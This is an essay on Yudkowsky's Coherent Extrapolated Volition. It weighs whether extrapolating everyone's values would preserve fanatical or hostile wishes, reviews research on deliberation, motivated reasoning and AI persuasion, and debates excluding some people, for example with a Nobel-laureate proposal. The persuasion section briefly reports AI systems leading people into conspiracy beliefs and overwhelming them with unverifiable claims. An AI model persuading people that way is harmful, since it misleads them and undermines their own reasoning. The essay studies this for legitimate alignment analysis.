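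Yudkowsky saw part of this problem. He asked what would happen if only a few people wished to be better strongly enough for their nastiness to be set aside in the extrapolation. He doubted that most people lacked this wish, since it seemed to exist in every culture. But he called his impression "worthless reasoning", and noted that historians seldom record interviews with people who are less kind or wise than average. Some acts of kindness may be famous partly because people prefer to pass on such stories.

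Yudkowsky wrote that extrapolating volition seeks out "the light in human nature", but added, "I think. I'm not sure about this part." He believed that the light existed but doubted whether this procedure would find it. If it did not, he conceded, CEV could in theory do "arbitrarily awful things". He also said that he would refuse to help with some things even if people's extrapolated volitions agreed on them, and he thought that a CEV should refuse too. The essay doesn't explain how a CEV could refuse something that everyone's extrapolated volitions supported.

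### When a belief and a value support each other

In *David Althaus's Shortform*, Althaus says his two biggest worries about people's values are fanatical ideology and malevolent personality traits such as sadism, psychopathy and spitefulness. A sadist may disown or endorse his hostility, and the AI could find out which by asking whether he wants to keep it. A fanatic's hostility is harder to classify because it often depends on beliefs that his values forbid him to question.

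An inquisitor might want heretics burned because he believes that God commands it. He might also believe that doubting God is a sin, and so refuse to look at evidence against the command. If God commands no such thing and the AI corrects that belief first, the inquisitor no longer has a reason to burn anyone, and his hostility looks mistaken. If the AI instead starts by asking which parts of himself he wants to keep, he asks it to protect his faith from doubt. His hostility then survives and looks like something he endorses.

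What happens to the heretics therefore depends on the order of the steps. Yudkowsky suggested that if people's volitions did not agree at first, the AI might try the steps in a second order, and choose between the two orders only by whether the result was coherent. The inquisitor might then keep or lose his wish because of how well billions of other people's volitions agreed, even though the extrapolation is supposed to find out what he really wants.

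Yudkowsky's measure of muddle is one way to examine such a person. He imagines a Fred who refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but who would still be indignant and bewildered to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls Fred's volition on the matter muddled, which means that it should carry less weight. The inquisitor is muddled in the same way if he would be appalled to learn that he had burned people for nothing. But he might say that obedience was worth having even if nobody had given the order. He would then value obedience for its own sake, and by this measure his volition would not be muddled.

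Fred will eventually open his box and find it empty, but the inquisitor may never discover anything he would accept as evidence that he is mistaken. To apply the test, the AI would have to predict how the inquisitor would react to a discovery that he would do everything he could to avoid.

This difficulty came up throughout a LessWrong debate about whether an AI that faithfully promoted human values would be dangerous. A critic claimed, without offering survey evidence, that most people today would deny women full rights and want gay people persecuted. He said these were values, not errors that information would correct, and pointed out that opponents of gay marriage do not base their view on calculations about long-term welfare. Another participant feared that CEV would include a wish for many of his friends to die. Someone replied that many opponents of gay marriage hold their view partly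 because they think a god requires it, so it might not survive if they learned that there was no such god.

Participants in a related discussion disagreed about how believers would take this. One observed that many people would die to stop anyone from erasing their faith. Another replied that they would resist only because they thought their faith was true, and that nobody would refuse more knowledge if they knew it was real. The reply is probably right about believers who care most about the truth, but people whose communities treat doubt as betrayal may have learned to value loyalty more.

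Secular ideologies raise the same problem. The participants discussed people who want humanity to die out for the sake of nature. One thought these people were mistaken about means, since they expected humans to destroy nature and a superintelligence could protect it. Another replied that this depends on what they mean by nature. They might be satisfied if they mean forests and reefs, which the AI could save. But if they mean a world that no mind has arranged, an AI that looks after every forest has already destroyed it, and they would still want humanity and its machines gone, however much they learned.

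Extrapolation might also change the values of people who expect it to cure other people's hostility. One sceptic noticed that optimists always expected other people's extrapolated values to move towards what the optimists already believed. He asked whether they expected to lose an equal share of their own values, and which ones. The optimists could answer that they had already thought harder than their opponents, but an inquisitor would give the same answer.

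Losing hatred would not always make a person harmless. Another participant suggested that people could consistently keep most traditional rules about social roles without consistently endorsing malice towards anyone. A man might feel only affection for his wife and daughters and still believe that women should obey their husbands. His wish is hostile in the sense used here, because he wants other people kept subordinate. An AI that removed all spite from its model of him would leave that wish unchanged.

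In 2021 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about these questions on LessWrong, wrote that he found human morality scary because he thought most people take theirs from competition for status within their groups, which has led groups to adopt extreme beliefs. He thought only moral philosophers and a few others know they are confused about morality and want to correct their views by reasoning, though many people who work on AI safety assume this of others generally. If he is right, most people would have little wish to correct their values, and the clause about being "more the people we wished we were" could make them purer members of their own movement.

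One reply drew a more hopeful conclusion from similar facts. It argued that people spend far less time and money on their professed moral ideals than those ideals require, so what they say about morality is poor evidence of what they want. A man may call for the punishment of heretics mainly so that his friends will admire him, and he might drop his hostility if the AI showed him another way to be admired. The economist David Friedman argued that status need not be scarce, because each person can belong to a group that ranks its members by what that person does best.

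This hopeful reply depends on who the man is with while he reflects. If the AI modelled him alone, he would have nobody to impress. But Yudkowsky wanted the AI to model people growing up together, so the man's friends would be there too and might keep admiring him for his zeal. After enough years of their praise, he might come to want heretics punished even when nobody was watching.

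## What studies of real people show

A zealot's friends might talk him out of his zeal or deeper into it, and researchers have seen both happen in real groups. Nobody has extrapolated a person's volition, however. Experimenters can only give people a small amount of what extrapolation would provide, such as a weekend of balanced information, an extra minute of thought or a talk with a well-informed AI, and measure what changes.

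Political scientists use the term "full-consideration" attitudes for something close to extrapolated opinions. *Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, defines them as the attitudes people would hold if they had unlimited information and gave it unlimited reflection. Many people believe that good public discussion moves opinions towards these attitudes. But nobody can observe them, so a study can show that people changed their minds but needs a further argument to show that they moved closer to their full-consideration attitudes.

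### Mixed groups and like-minded groups

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling, in which randomly selected citizens answer a survey, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups and then answer the survey again. The best-known American example is "America in One Room", held over a long weekend in 2019. In *How Polarized is America . . . Really?*, Dennis, Fishkin and colleagues describe a sample of 523 registered voters from 47 states and a control group of 844. The issues were immigration, healthcare, the economy and taxes, the environment, and foreign policy.

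According to Stanford University (2021), Democrats and Republicans were extremely polarised on 26 of the 49 proposals under discussion before the weekend. Afterwards, they had moved closer together on 22 of the 26, and 19 of those movements were statistically significant. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) compared the participants with the control group and called the changes large.

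One of the largest changes was in Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries, which fell from 79% to 40% (Colorado Politics, 2026). Many immigrants would consider this policy hostile. Many of these Republicans had worried that immigrants paid no taxes and might commit crimes. During the weekend they learned that undocumented immigrants pay sales and Social Security taxes and have low crime rates. Those who changed their minds because of these facts had been hostile because of mistaken beliefs, and they lost that hostility within a few days of learning more.

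The participants also met people unlike themselves. Larry Diamond, one of the organisers, thought they developed empathy, and attitudes shifted as people learned how a policy would affect others in the room. The weekend combined two of Yudkowsky's clauses, knowing more and growing up together, so the overall result can't show how much each contributed. The survey also asked about policies, which are mostly means to other ends. A voter could stop supporting mass deportation and still care as much as before about public order and public spending.

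The moderation may not have lasted. In a teaching summary, PolicyEd (2022) says participants became more moderate in the short run and more engaged in civic life in the long run, and asks students why people "ultimately went back to their old views". Someone who goes home to the same friends and news may forget what they learned or stop believing it. An AI could keep its model of a person from forgetting, but it would still have to decide whom the simulated person spends time with.

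A smaller experiment in Colorado shows why it matters whom people talk to. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes how 63 citizens discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. People from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, talked only to one another, as did people from conservative Colorado Springs. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. Views within each group also became more alike, while the division between the two cities grew.

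In *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), Schkade and colleagues also report that even people's anonymous statements became more extreme and more alike, so participants were not just trying to impress their neighbours. This makes the worry about the zealot and his admiring friends more plausible.

Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarise in this way. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2000) attributes this to the unusual setting, in which participants receive briefing materials with competing claims of fact and value on each issue. Membership also differed, since America in One Room mixed voters from the whole country. Because the two events differed in several ways, comparing them cannot show whether either the mixed membership or the briefing materials alone would have been enough to prevent polarisation.

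Yudkowsky says that people should grow up together, but not who should be grouped with whom. If the AI let each modelled person choose their own companions, as most people do in real life, it might reproduce the Colorado results. If it grouped everyone with strangers and gave them balanced reading, the results might be more like Fishkin's. But someone would have to decide what counts as balanced, and a devout person, for example, may not agree that a fair briefing on heresy gives heretics equal space.

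### Whether skill and expertise reduce bias

Thinking better might also not make people fairer. Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues tested this in a 2013 study of 1,111 American adults, published in a journal in 2017. Some participants saw figures on whether a skin cream cured a rash. Among patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse, while among those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Patients did better without the cream, since 84% of those who didn't use it improved, against 75% of those who did. Someone who compared only the 223 with the 107 would wrongly conclude that the cream works.

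Other participants saw the same kind of table, but with figures on crime in cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers were better at reading the skin-cream table, but on the gun table their skill helped mostly when the right answer suited their politics. Highly numerate partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to get the answer right when it suited their politics than when it didn't. For less numerate partisans, the difference was 25 points. Kahan argues that skilled people check an unwelcome answer until they find what is wrong with it, but accept a welcome one at a glance.

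This would be a small-scale example of amplification, because people would be using extra ability to serve a loyalty they already have. But the finding is disputed. Ballarini and Sloman, in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, also found that people's politics biased their reasoning, but did not find that numerate people were more biased than others. The Cultural Cognition Project (2017), Kahan's own research group, questioned in a post on its website whether their study was a convincing replication.

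Even if Kahan is right, his result applies only to part of CEV. If an AI told its model of a partisan what the table showed and made sure he understood it, he could not misread it. The danger is greater if the AI first makes him cleverer and then lets him judge which facts to accept.

Professional philosophers have spent years practising the careful thought that extrapolation would add. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. Program A will save 200 of them, while Program B has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Another version describes the same programs by how many people will die.

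Among the philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the first such scenario they read was worded in terms of saving people, and 79% did when it was worded in terms of people dying. The figures for the other participants were 43% and 83%. Since the outcomes were the same in both versions, at least 47 in every 100 philosophers would apparently have answered differently if they had read the other one.

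The order of the questions also affected participants' answers. In a scenario called Switch, someone diverts a runaway boxcar from five people onto a track where it kills one. In Push, someone saves the five by shoving a hiker into the boxcar's path. When participants read Switch first, 24% rated the two acts as equally good or bad, compared with 45% when they read Push first. Philosophers were no less affected than other participants, and the effect was no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems or said they already had a stable opinion.

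Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half the participants to consider other wordings and arguments on both sides, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. The median response time for the first boxcar scenario rose from 49 to 98 seconds. The extra thought led fewer people to rate the two boxcar cases equally, but it didn't reduce the effects of wording or order.

Someone who knew everything and thought for a thousand years might not be swayed by such effects, and results from people who reflected for a minute and a half are weak evidence against that. Schwitzgebel and Cushman are still inclined to think that enough expertise would help. Their participants' general principles were also steadier than their judgments of cases. About 60% of the philosophers held that it is worse to use someone's death as a means than to cause it as a side effect, whichever scenario they saw first.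 However, in 2012 the same researchers had found that order changed agreement with this principle by 16 points.

These results give some support to Carlsmith's suspicion that people's values depend on the order in which they learn things. An AI could check for this by running its model of a person through both orders. But it would have to think of the right variations to try, which is harder for a whole life than for two scenarios about a boxcar.

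### Whether reflection pushes moral views in one direction

Extrapolation would be less worrying if reflection predictably moved people towards similar moral views. Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) reported a result of this kind in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*. They used three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

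Some participants solved the puzzles before judging three dilemmas about killing one person to save others, and the rest solved them afterwards. They rated the killing from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Paxton and colleagues expected the puzzles to put people in a reflective mood and make them more willing to accept the killing, the utilitarian answer. *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)* (Pereira, 2024), a Stanford course project, gives the original figures, its own, and those from earlier replication attempts by Attie and Knobe (2017) and Fereday (2019).

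| Study | People analysed | Average rating, puzzles first | Average rating, dilemmas first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paxton and colleagues | 92 | 3.77 | 3.25 |
| Attie and Knobe | about 300 | 3.19 | 2.99 |
| Fereday | 82 | 3.54 | 3.66 |
| Pereira | 160 | 2.74 | 2.96 |

The original difference was moderate (0.43 standard deviations) and only just statistically significant. None of the three later differences was significant, and two were in the opposite direction. Paxton and colleagues replicated their result in 2014 with a different dilemma, but that test had fewer than twenty participants. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two attempts, both of which failed. One was part of a larger project. *Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy* (Cova et al., 2018) repeated 40 studies and succeeded with about 70% of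 them, so this study did worse than most in its field.

In a second experiment, Paxton and colleagues gave participants either a strong or a weak argument that consensual incest between adult siblings is morally acceptable. They reported that the strong argument had more influence than the weak one when people had time to think about it. However, *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment: Two Preregistered Replications* (2022) reports two larger studies of Czech students, with 347 and 717 participants, in which two minutes of thought made no difference to how much the strength of the argument mattered. In the larger study, the strong argument had very slightly more influence overall.

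In a more recent experiment, by contrast, people who thought about reasons for their choices paid more attention to moral rules but no more to consequences, according to *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025). If both this result and Paxton's original result were true, reflection would push people in different directions depending on how an experimenter prompted it.

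These experiments are a very weak test of the idea that fully rational people would agree, because solving three puzzles doesn't make someone close to fully rational. They do count against the common assumption in arguments about CEV that a little reflection already moves people towards one's own moral theory and that more would bring them to accept it fully. The evidence better supports the claim that brief reflection has small and unreliable effects on moral judgment.

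### Whether a changed mind shows reflection or persuasion

Conversations with AI have produced much larger changes. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Each then had a short conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which answered the evidence they had given. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still as low two months later.

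This looks like a modest version of what the AI in CEV would do when it corrects a false belief. The believers were given the best answers to their own reasons, and their change of mind lasted. But similar conversations can also mislead people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which AI led people to adopt conspiracy theories as well as to reject them.

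Hackenburg and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a political position on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how many more points people's ratings moved with each kind of persuader than in the control group.

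| Persuader | Effect in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI, limited to human length and speed | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | 13.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Its average reply had 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. The unlimited AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, and the limited one made about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted how much people changed their views better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell who was misleading them. Whether they thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated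 to the share of that partner's claims that were false.

Someone who hears 37 relevant claims and cannot check any of them may be reasonable to change their mind, so this result need not mean that people gave way to volume without thinking. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that each claim might persuade a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that suits a particular listener, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Only the last of these looks clearly different from reflection, and their data cannot separate the three.

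An extrapolated person would be better protected against false claims, because they would know which ones were false. They might be no better protected against an advocate who misleads without lying, by presenting only true claims that support one side. To test whether a modelled person has reflected or merely met a good advocate, the AI could have an equally good advocate argue the opposite case. If each advocate could win the person over, the AI would learn more about the advocates than about the person's volition.

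Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 of the participants five to ten months later, a follow-up they hadn't planned when they registered the experiments. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Compared with the control group, people in the fourth experiment gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI, and about 7 pence more after talking to a professional canvasser. When participants received another £1 four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

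How long a change lasts doesn't reliably show whether it came from reflection or persuasion. People can forget good reasons, and a child may keep a prejudice for life because a parent repeated it often enough. The belief that a particular conspiracy happened is also narrower than an attitude towards a policy, which people may hear about every week from others who disagree with the AI. An AI could also make any change in its model of a person permanent by not modelling the months in which the change would have faded.

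### How common hostile dispositions are

Most participants in these studies were ordinary citizens, and average results are weak evidence about the few people who might want others to suffer. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann focus on people with strong traits of psychopathy, sadism, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends). They argue that rulers with such traits were responsible for some of history's worst atrocities. They worry mainly that such people may gain power, whereas CEV would include them whether or not they had power.

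Estimates of how common psychopathy is depend heavily on the measure. Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) combined 15 studies covering 11,497 adults in the general population and estimated that 4.5% had psychopathy. The estimate fell to 1.2% when they used only studies based on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which trained raters score using interviews and records. Psychopathy is also a matter of degree, so any percentage depends on where researchers put the cut-off.

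Sadism is harder to measure, because few people admit to it. Buckels and colleagues (2013) offered 71 students a choice of unpleasant jobs, including killing live bugs in a coffee grinder, helping someone else kill them, cleaning toilets and enduring icy water. The students didn't know that the grinder had been modified so it wouldn't harm the bugs. About 27% chose to kill the bugs, and they scored higher on a sadism questionnaire than the others. Some of them may have just wanted to avoid the toilets and icy water, and someone willing to kill a bug may be horrified at the idea of hurting a person.

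Support for political violence is one rough sign of fanaticism. Westwood and colleagues (2022) noted that earlier survey estimates of American support ranged from 8% to 40%. In four experiments with 4,904 people, they asked about specific acts and accounted for inattentive respondents. Their median estimate was 2.9%, compared with 18.5% in the earlier surveys. Even the lower figure includes people who would tell a pollster they support violence but never want it to happen. It also leaves out fanatics who want the state to persecute people by law.

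These figures don't estimate how many people would have hostile extrapolated volitions. Psychopathy, for example, involves shallow emotions, impulsiveness and a lack of remorse, and a person can have all of these without wanting anyone to suffer. An impulsive man who hurts people when he is angry might stop if he had the self-control he wishes for. A colder man might not want to change, but in a world of abundance he might gain nothing by harming anyone. The most worrying people are those who endorse their hostility, and no survey has measured how many of them there are.

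People without psychopathic traits today could also become hostile under extrapolation. Suppose, using invented rates, that 1.2% of people are psychopaths and that one in ten of them, or 0.12% of the population, would want to harm others after extrapolation. If only one in a hundred of the remaining 98.8% came to want the same by following some doctrine to its conclusion, they would make up another 0.99%, about eight times as many. Screening out every psychopath would then miss most of the people who would want to harm others. How much harm the total of about 1.1% could do depends on how the AI combines people's volitions, including how easily a few people who refuse every bargain can ruin the result for everyone else.

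## Reasons to leave some people out, and the replies

If even one person in a hundred would want to harm others after extrapolation, it is natural to ask why the AI should count that person's volition at all. Leaving people out need not mean neglecting them, because those who remain may care what happens to them, as voters care about children. The argument for exclusion has four premises:

1. After extrapolation, some people would want things that the rest of us would find terrible.
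2. CEV would give their wishes enough weight to change what the AI does.
3. The people who build the AI can tell in advance who they are.
4. The builders may act on that judgement and leave them out.

The conclusion depends on all four. Someone could expect many people to become dangerous and still oppose excluding them, either because nobody can identify them or because nobody has the right to exclude them.

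### Terrible by whose standards

Extrapolation would probably remove some hostile values, and others might survive. But a result that horrifies us now is not necessarily bad, as the example of the Americans of 1800 shows. Yudkowsky lists several reasons he might dislike what CEV did. He might have missed an argument, or be the sort of person who finds fault with everything. The extrapolation might have gone wrong, or his own extrapolated volition might disagree with humanity's. He denies that CEV would have any moral authority, and says he would not be obliged to change his opinions to match it.

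If someone were horrified by the outcome only because he had missed an argument, his horror would be no reason to exclude anyone. Arbital therefore describes a case in which the AI's sponsors would still reject the outcome after their own extrapolation, and after allowing for the fact that they were not born with a special right to decide humanity's fate. Nothing they could learn would change their minds. Nobody knows whether the real world is like this, but the case is coherent, which is enough to make the first premise a serious worry.

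### Why indifference would be enough

The main argument for exclusion is Yudkowsky's own example from 2004, in which only 20% of people are kind or would become kind when extrapolated. Yudkowsky calls the rest "bastards", but the example only requires them to be ordinarily selfish. They would not vote for a world that was bad for themselves, but they would lose nothing under a rule that lets people torture minds on their own computers, so that rule would pass.

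A majority could allow torture even if hardly any of its members were cruel. A landlord may treat his tenants well and still vote against housing inspections because he doesn't want officials in his own home. Similarly, most people might want privacy for their own computers and not think about what happens on other people's. A few sadists would then be free to torture simulated minds on theirs. A search for sadists would identify those few, but not the voters who had made the torture legal.

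The majority must want something for itself, though, because if the 80% did not care about the rule, the 20% could have the torture banned without opposition. How much the 80% must want their freedom depends on how the AI counts wishes. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 people each object to the torture with a strength of 1 and that everyone's wishes are equally clear.

| How the AI counts | How strongly each of the 80 must want the freedom |
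|---|---|
| One vote each | Any amount above 0 |
| By strength | More than 0.25 |
| By strength, with objections counting one and a half times, when the 20 propose a ban | More than 0.17 |
| By strength, with objections counting one and a half times, when the 80 propose a permission | More than 0.375 |

Yudkowsky's story works most easily under a simple vote. His rules about strength would give the 20% some protection, particularly if the AI had to grant permission before anyone could create minds. They would have less if people could create minds until the AI stopped them, because the 80% would then be the ones objecting.

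Arbital's later version therefore assumes more than indifference. In the toy model, the 90% who would enjoy ruling over artificial people would outweigh the other 10% if each wanted this with a strength of only 0.11. So the second premise could be true without many people being hostile, if a large majority liked something that happened to be terrible for minds that had no vote.

Yudkowsky also suggests that the 80% might rewrite the procedure to count only themselves, or might make sure that the other 20% grew up selfish as well. Including everyone at the start therefore does not guarantee that everyone will stay included. He wrote that, as he then understood CEV, this was "a real possibility".

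### Why Yudkowsky left the procedure alone

Yudkowsky nevertheless opposed changing the procedure to rule it out. Each added rule makes the program more complicated and gives the programmers another chance to make a mistake. They might also forbid something that made more sense than they realised. He saw no point in using CEV if the programmers would keep adjusting it until it gave the answer they already considered right. An unaltered CEV might have led to a kinder humanity anyway, and he thought the programmers would then be ashamed of having meddled out of distrust for other people.

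A reader, Christian Rovner, said that the 80% case made him very uncomfortable. Yudkowsky answered that Rovner evidently believed in rights that hold whatever anyone thinks of them. But an AI could learn about such rights only from people who believe in them, and most extrapolated people might not. Yudkowsky guessed that whatever replaced the first version of CEV would contain a bill of rights. He would not write one into the first version because he expected that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

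This is a good reason for humility about a long list of rights, but a weaker one for humility about torture. A programmer who would get three of ten rights wrong might still be nearly certain about one of them. The difficulty is writing that right so that a superintelligence would apply it correctly. A ban on torturing "minds" requires a definition of a mind, and a bad definition could leave some victims unprotected or forbid something harmless.

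Yudkowsky objected to steering the result, but he allowed the programmers to reject a CEV they want no part of, either by not running it or by switching it off before the final decision to let it act. They could then try something else, such as extrapolating an idealised human being with a push towards altruism, or an imaginary civilisation of people from "the 99% niceness bracket". So he did not rule out selecting for kindness, but treated it as something to try after a failure. The people selected would be imaginary, so no living person would gain extra votes.

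He would allow about three attempts. Choosing among three options gives the programmers log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future, and choosing among sixteen would give them 4 bits. He thought anyone who needed to look through sixteen had failed to understand the problem.

Arbital explains why the usual reasons for sharing control would fail in the 90% case. Fairness to the majority would conflict with fairness to the artificial people whom the majority would hurt. The majority didn't sponsor the project, and its permission wasn't needed, so the sponsors would not betray anyone by leaving it out. The sponsors also could not defer to the majority as wiser, because the case assumes that their own extrapolated selves would still disagree with it. To handle this case, the page proposes a check by the project's contributors after the AI has extrapolated everyone, which leaves open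 the possibility that everybody's volition will turn out well.

### A group of Nobel laureates

*In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, a 2011 LessWrong post, proposes extrapolating the volition of a chosen group instead of everyone. The author suggests Nobel Prize winners, excluding winners of the Peace Prize because that award is more political. The author shares Yudkowsky's objection to a separate CEV for each individual, and thinks that extrapolating only one person is too risky because that person might be a psychopath. The post compares a CEV of everyone with a CEV of a chosen group on six criteria.

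One consideration is whether people would think of the same choice without discussing it. Game theorists call such a choice a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling. The author concedes that the most obvious group is everyone, but thinks many people who wanted a smaller group would independently think of Nobel laureates.

Another reason to leave some people out is practicality. The AI might need detailed recordings of more than seven billion brains before anyone switched it on, and some people would refuse to be recorded. If the CEV then shut itself down, the builders would have disrupted the whole world for nothing. If they had included only laureates, the failure would have wasted a lot of money and some eminent people's time.

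On safety, the author admits that a small group might fall under the influence of one person or ideology. But the author expects people who have devoted their lives to science to be more decent than average, and sees little reason to give humanity in general the benefit of the doubt.

The post also discusses "aesthetic standards." Even if nobody wanted anything evil, the values everyone shares might produce a dull future, such as one devoted entirely to pleasure, and the joy some people take in understanding the real world might be lost. The author concedes that extrapolation could lead an uneducated person to the same values as a laureate, but would rather start with refined values than rely on the programmers to get the extrapolation right.

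A group of similar people would also be more likely to agree, giving the AI a better chance of finding something to act on. On fairness, the author argues that losing a vote matters very little compared with all the joy and suffering that depend on the result. The chosen group might also decide to include everyone later.

The first commenter on *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* makes the hard-to-answer objection that Nobel laureates differ from other people mainly in intelligence. CEV already asks what people would want if they were more intelligent, so extrapolation would supply that difference if it works. The commenter also sees no reason to expect a strong link between great science and moral character, so even if extrapolation fails, the laureates' prizes are no evidence that they are kind.

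Another reader suggested the Pope and the Dalai Lama as more obvious moral choices. A third agreed that many people would name the Pope but doubted that they would enjoy living in a world based on his volition. How easily people can agree on a group is a separate question from whether the group is good.

The worry about unanimity also applies to agreement among laureates. Similar people may agree because they have found something true, in which case their agreement is useful, or because they share a mistake that a wider group would have challenged. An AI that looked only for agreement could not tell these two cases apart.

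### Larger groups and random groups

The post argues that a larger group is safer than one person because of the law of large numbers: a large sample tends to resemble the population it comes from. That is reassuring only if most of the population is decent, because if most people are not, a larger group makes a bad result more likely. If the 20% case is true and the builders pick people at random, one person has a 20% chance of being kind. The chance that most members are kind is about 6% in a group of five, and less than one in a billion in a group of 101.

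A commenter suggests using a random sample of humanity, or volunteers whom the builders screen for sociopathy. A random sample would solve most of the practical problem of scanning billions of brains. In a sample of 1,000 people, the share of kind people would usually be within 2.5 percentage points of the world's share, so the sample would reproduce the 20% case almost exactly. Only screening could make the group better than humanity, so the proposal depends on whether anyone can tell in advance whom to leave out.

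### Whether anyone can tell in advance

Anyone screening people would have to predict what they would want after extrapolation, which may differ greatly from how they behave now. Fred would fail a test today because he plans to kill Steve, but his extrapolated self would be horrified by the plan. A polite man with a strict doctrine might pass, and his extrapolated self might then follow the doctrine to a dreadful conclusion.

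A fairly accurate test would still make many mistakes. If 100 people in 10,000 had hostile volitions, a test that caught 80 of them but wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else would exclude 575 people, 495 of them harmless. The remaining 9,425 would include 20 people with hostile volitions, so their share would fall from 1% to about 0.2%.

Someone who fears an enormous catastrophe might accept this trade, since the 495 would lose only their influence and could still live well in the resulting world. But the figures depend on somebody knowing how accurate the test is. Doctors can check a medical test against patients who later fall ill, but nobody has ever seen an extrapolated volition to check this test against. If the test failed 5% of people because they belonged to an unpopular religion, the builders might never discover the error.

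The designers could instead extrapolate everyone first and then exclude people according to the result. Fred would keep his vote, but the polite man would lose his. This answers the objection about people who would have changed, but somebody must still decide which of the extrapolated people are good enough. If they are judged by a standard chosen in advance, any mistakes in that standard will remain. If the extrapolated people decide by majority, the 80% in Yudkowsky's case would judge the 20%.

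Samantha Atkins, another reader, suggested that a few rare individuals might have a better vision than the rest of humanity. Yudkowsky replied that an AI could learn what "better" means only by looking at people's judgements of it. If the programmers defined wisdom and kindness themselves and had the AI search for leaders, he thought they would be taking over the world by proxy. He added that if the best people alive were still not good enough, the AI would have to extrapolate them further, and in that case he saw no reason not to extrapolate everyone.

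That last point is persuasive if extrapolation moves everyone towards similar values. But if the result depends on people's starting points, as it does for the woman who reads the egoist novel, the choice of whom to include could still change it. The case for leaving some people out is therefore strongest where extrapolation changes people little, which is also where a test of their present character would be most accurate.

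### What al-Qaeda's programmers would advise

Even if the builders could identify the dangerous people, they would still have to decide whether excluding them is permissible. A simple argument for excluding them is that the builders lose nothing by leaving more people out if adding them would not change the result, and gain if adding them would make it worse.

The argument would exclude people who would correct the builders' mistakes, because the builders would see those corrections as making things worse. By the same reasoning, each builder could exclude the others until only one person was left.

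Yudkowsky tests the judgement by imagining his enemies making it. His cautious al-Qaeda programmers want to destroy Israel and the United States and to make women subordinate to men, but they also fear ruining the future of Islam by mistake. One of them asks what advice they would give to an atheist American Jew who was writing a superintelligence, and suggests they follow it themselves.

Another al-Qaeda programmer would tell the American to implement the Qur'an. A colleague points out that the American would never agree, and that he might misinterpret it. Their advice has to be general enough to rescue someone from very deep mistakes, and they can persuade the American to follow it only if he would want them to follow it too. They decide to tell him to extrapolate a wiser version of himself and to include everyone in the world. "Exclude the people whose values are bad" is not advice that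 each side would want the other to follow, because the American and al-Qaeda would each use it to exclude the other.

Yudkowsky would delete each person's own name from their advice before reading it, so a selfish person would do no better. Someone called Dennis who thinks it fair that he should own the world would have to say what he would want if the builder were going to listen to someone else in his position.

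To see what the thought experiment assumes, suppose you value a future based on your own group at 10, one based on your enemies' group at −10, and one based on everyone at 4.

| Rule that both sides follow | You build the AI | Your enemies build it |
|---|---|---|
| Count only your own side | 10 | −10 |
| Count everyone | 4 | 4 |

If each side has a 50% chance of building the AI, counting only your own side is worth 0 on average, and counting everyone is worth 4. You would prefer to exclude your enemies only if your chance of building it were above 70%. Someone who already has the AI, and knows that the enemy does not, has a 100% chance and so would prefer to exclude the enemy.

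*In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* replies that builders know who they are and have no reason to act as if they did not. It would prefer al-Qaeda's programmers to include all of humanity, because the group they would choose would be worse than humanity, but it still supports including only Nobel laureates, because they would be better. It also points out that Yudkowsky had rejected a similar argument by the economist Robin Hanson, that people in a factual dispute should not assume they are the ones who are right.

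This reply is consistent, because the builders may be right about the laureates even though al-Qaeda would be wrong about its own group. The thought experiment shows that confidence is a poor guide here, since both groups are confident, but it cannot show that both are equally likely to be mistaken. The thought experiment is more persuasive as a proposal for an agreement. A builder who wants rivals to count everyone can ask this far more credibly if he has promised to do the same and they can check that he has done so.

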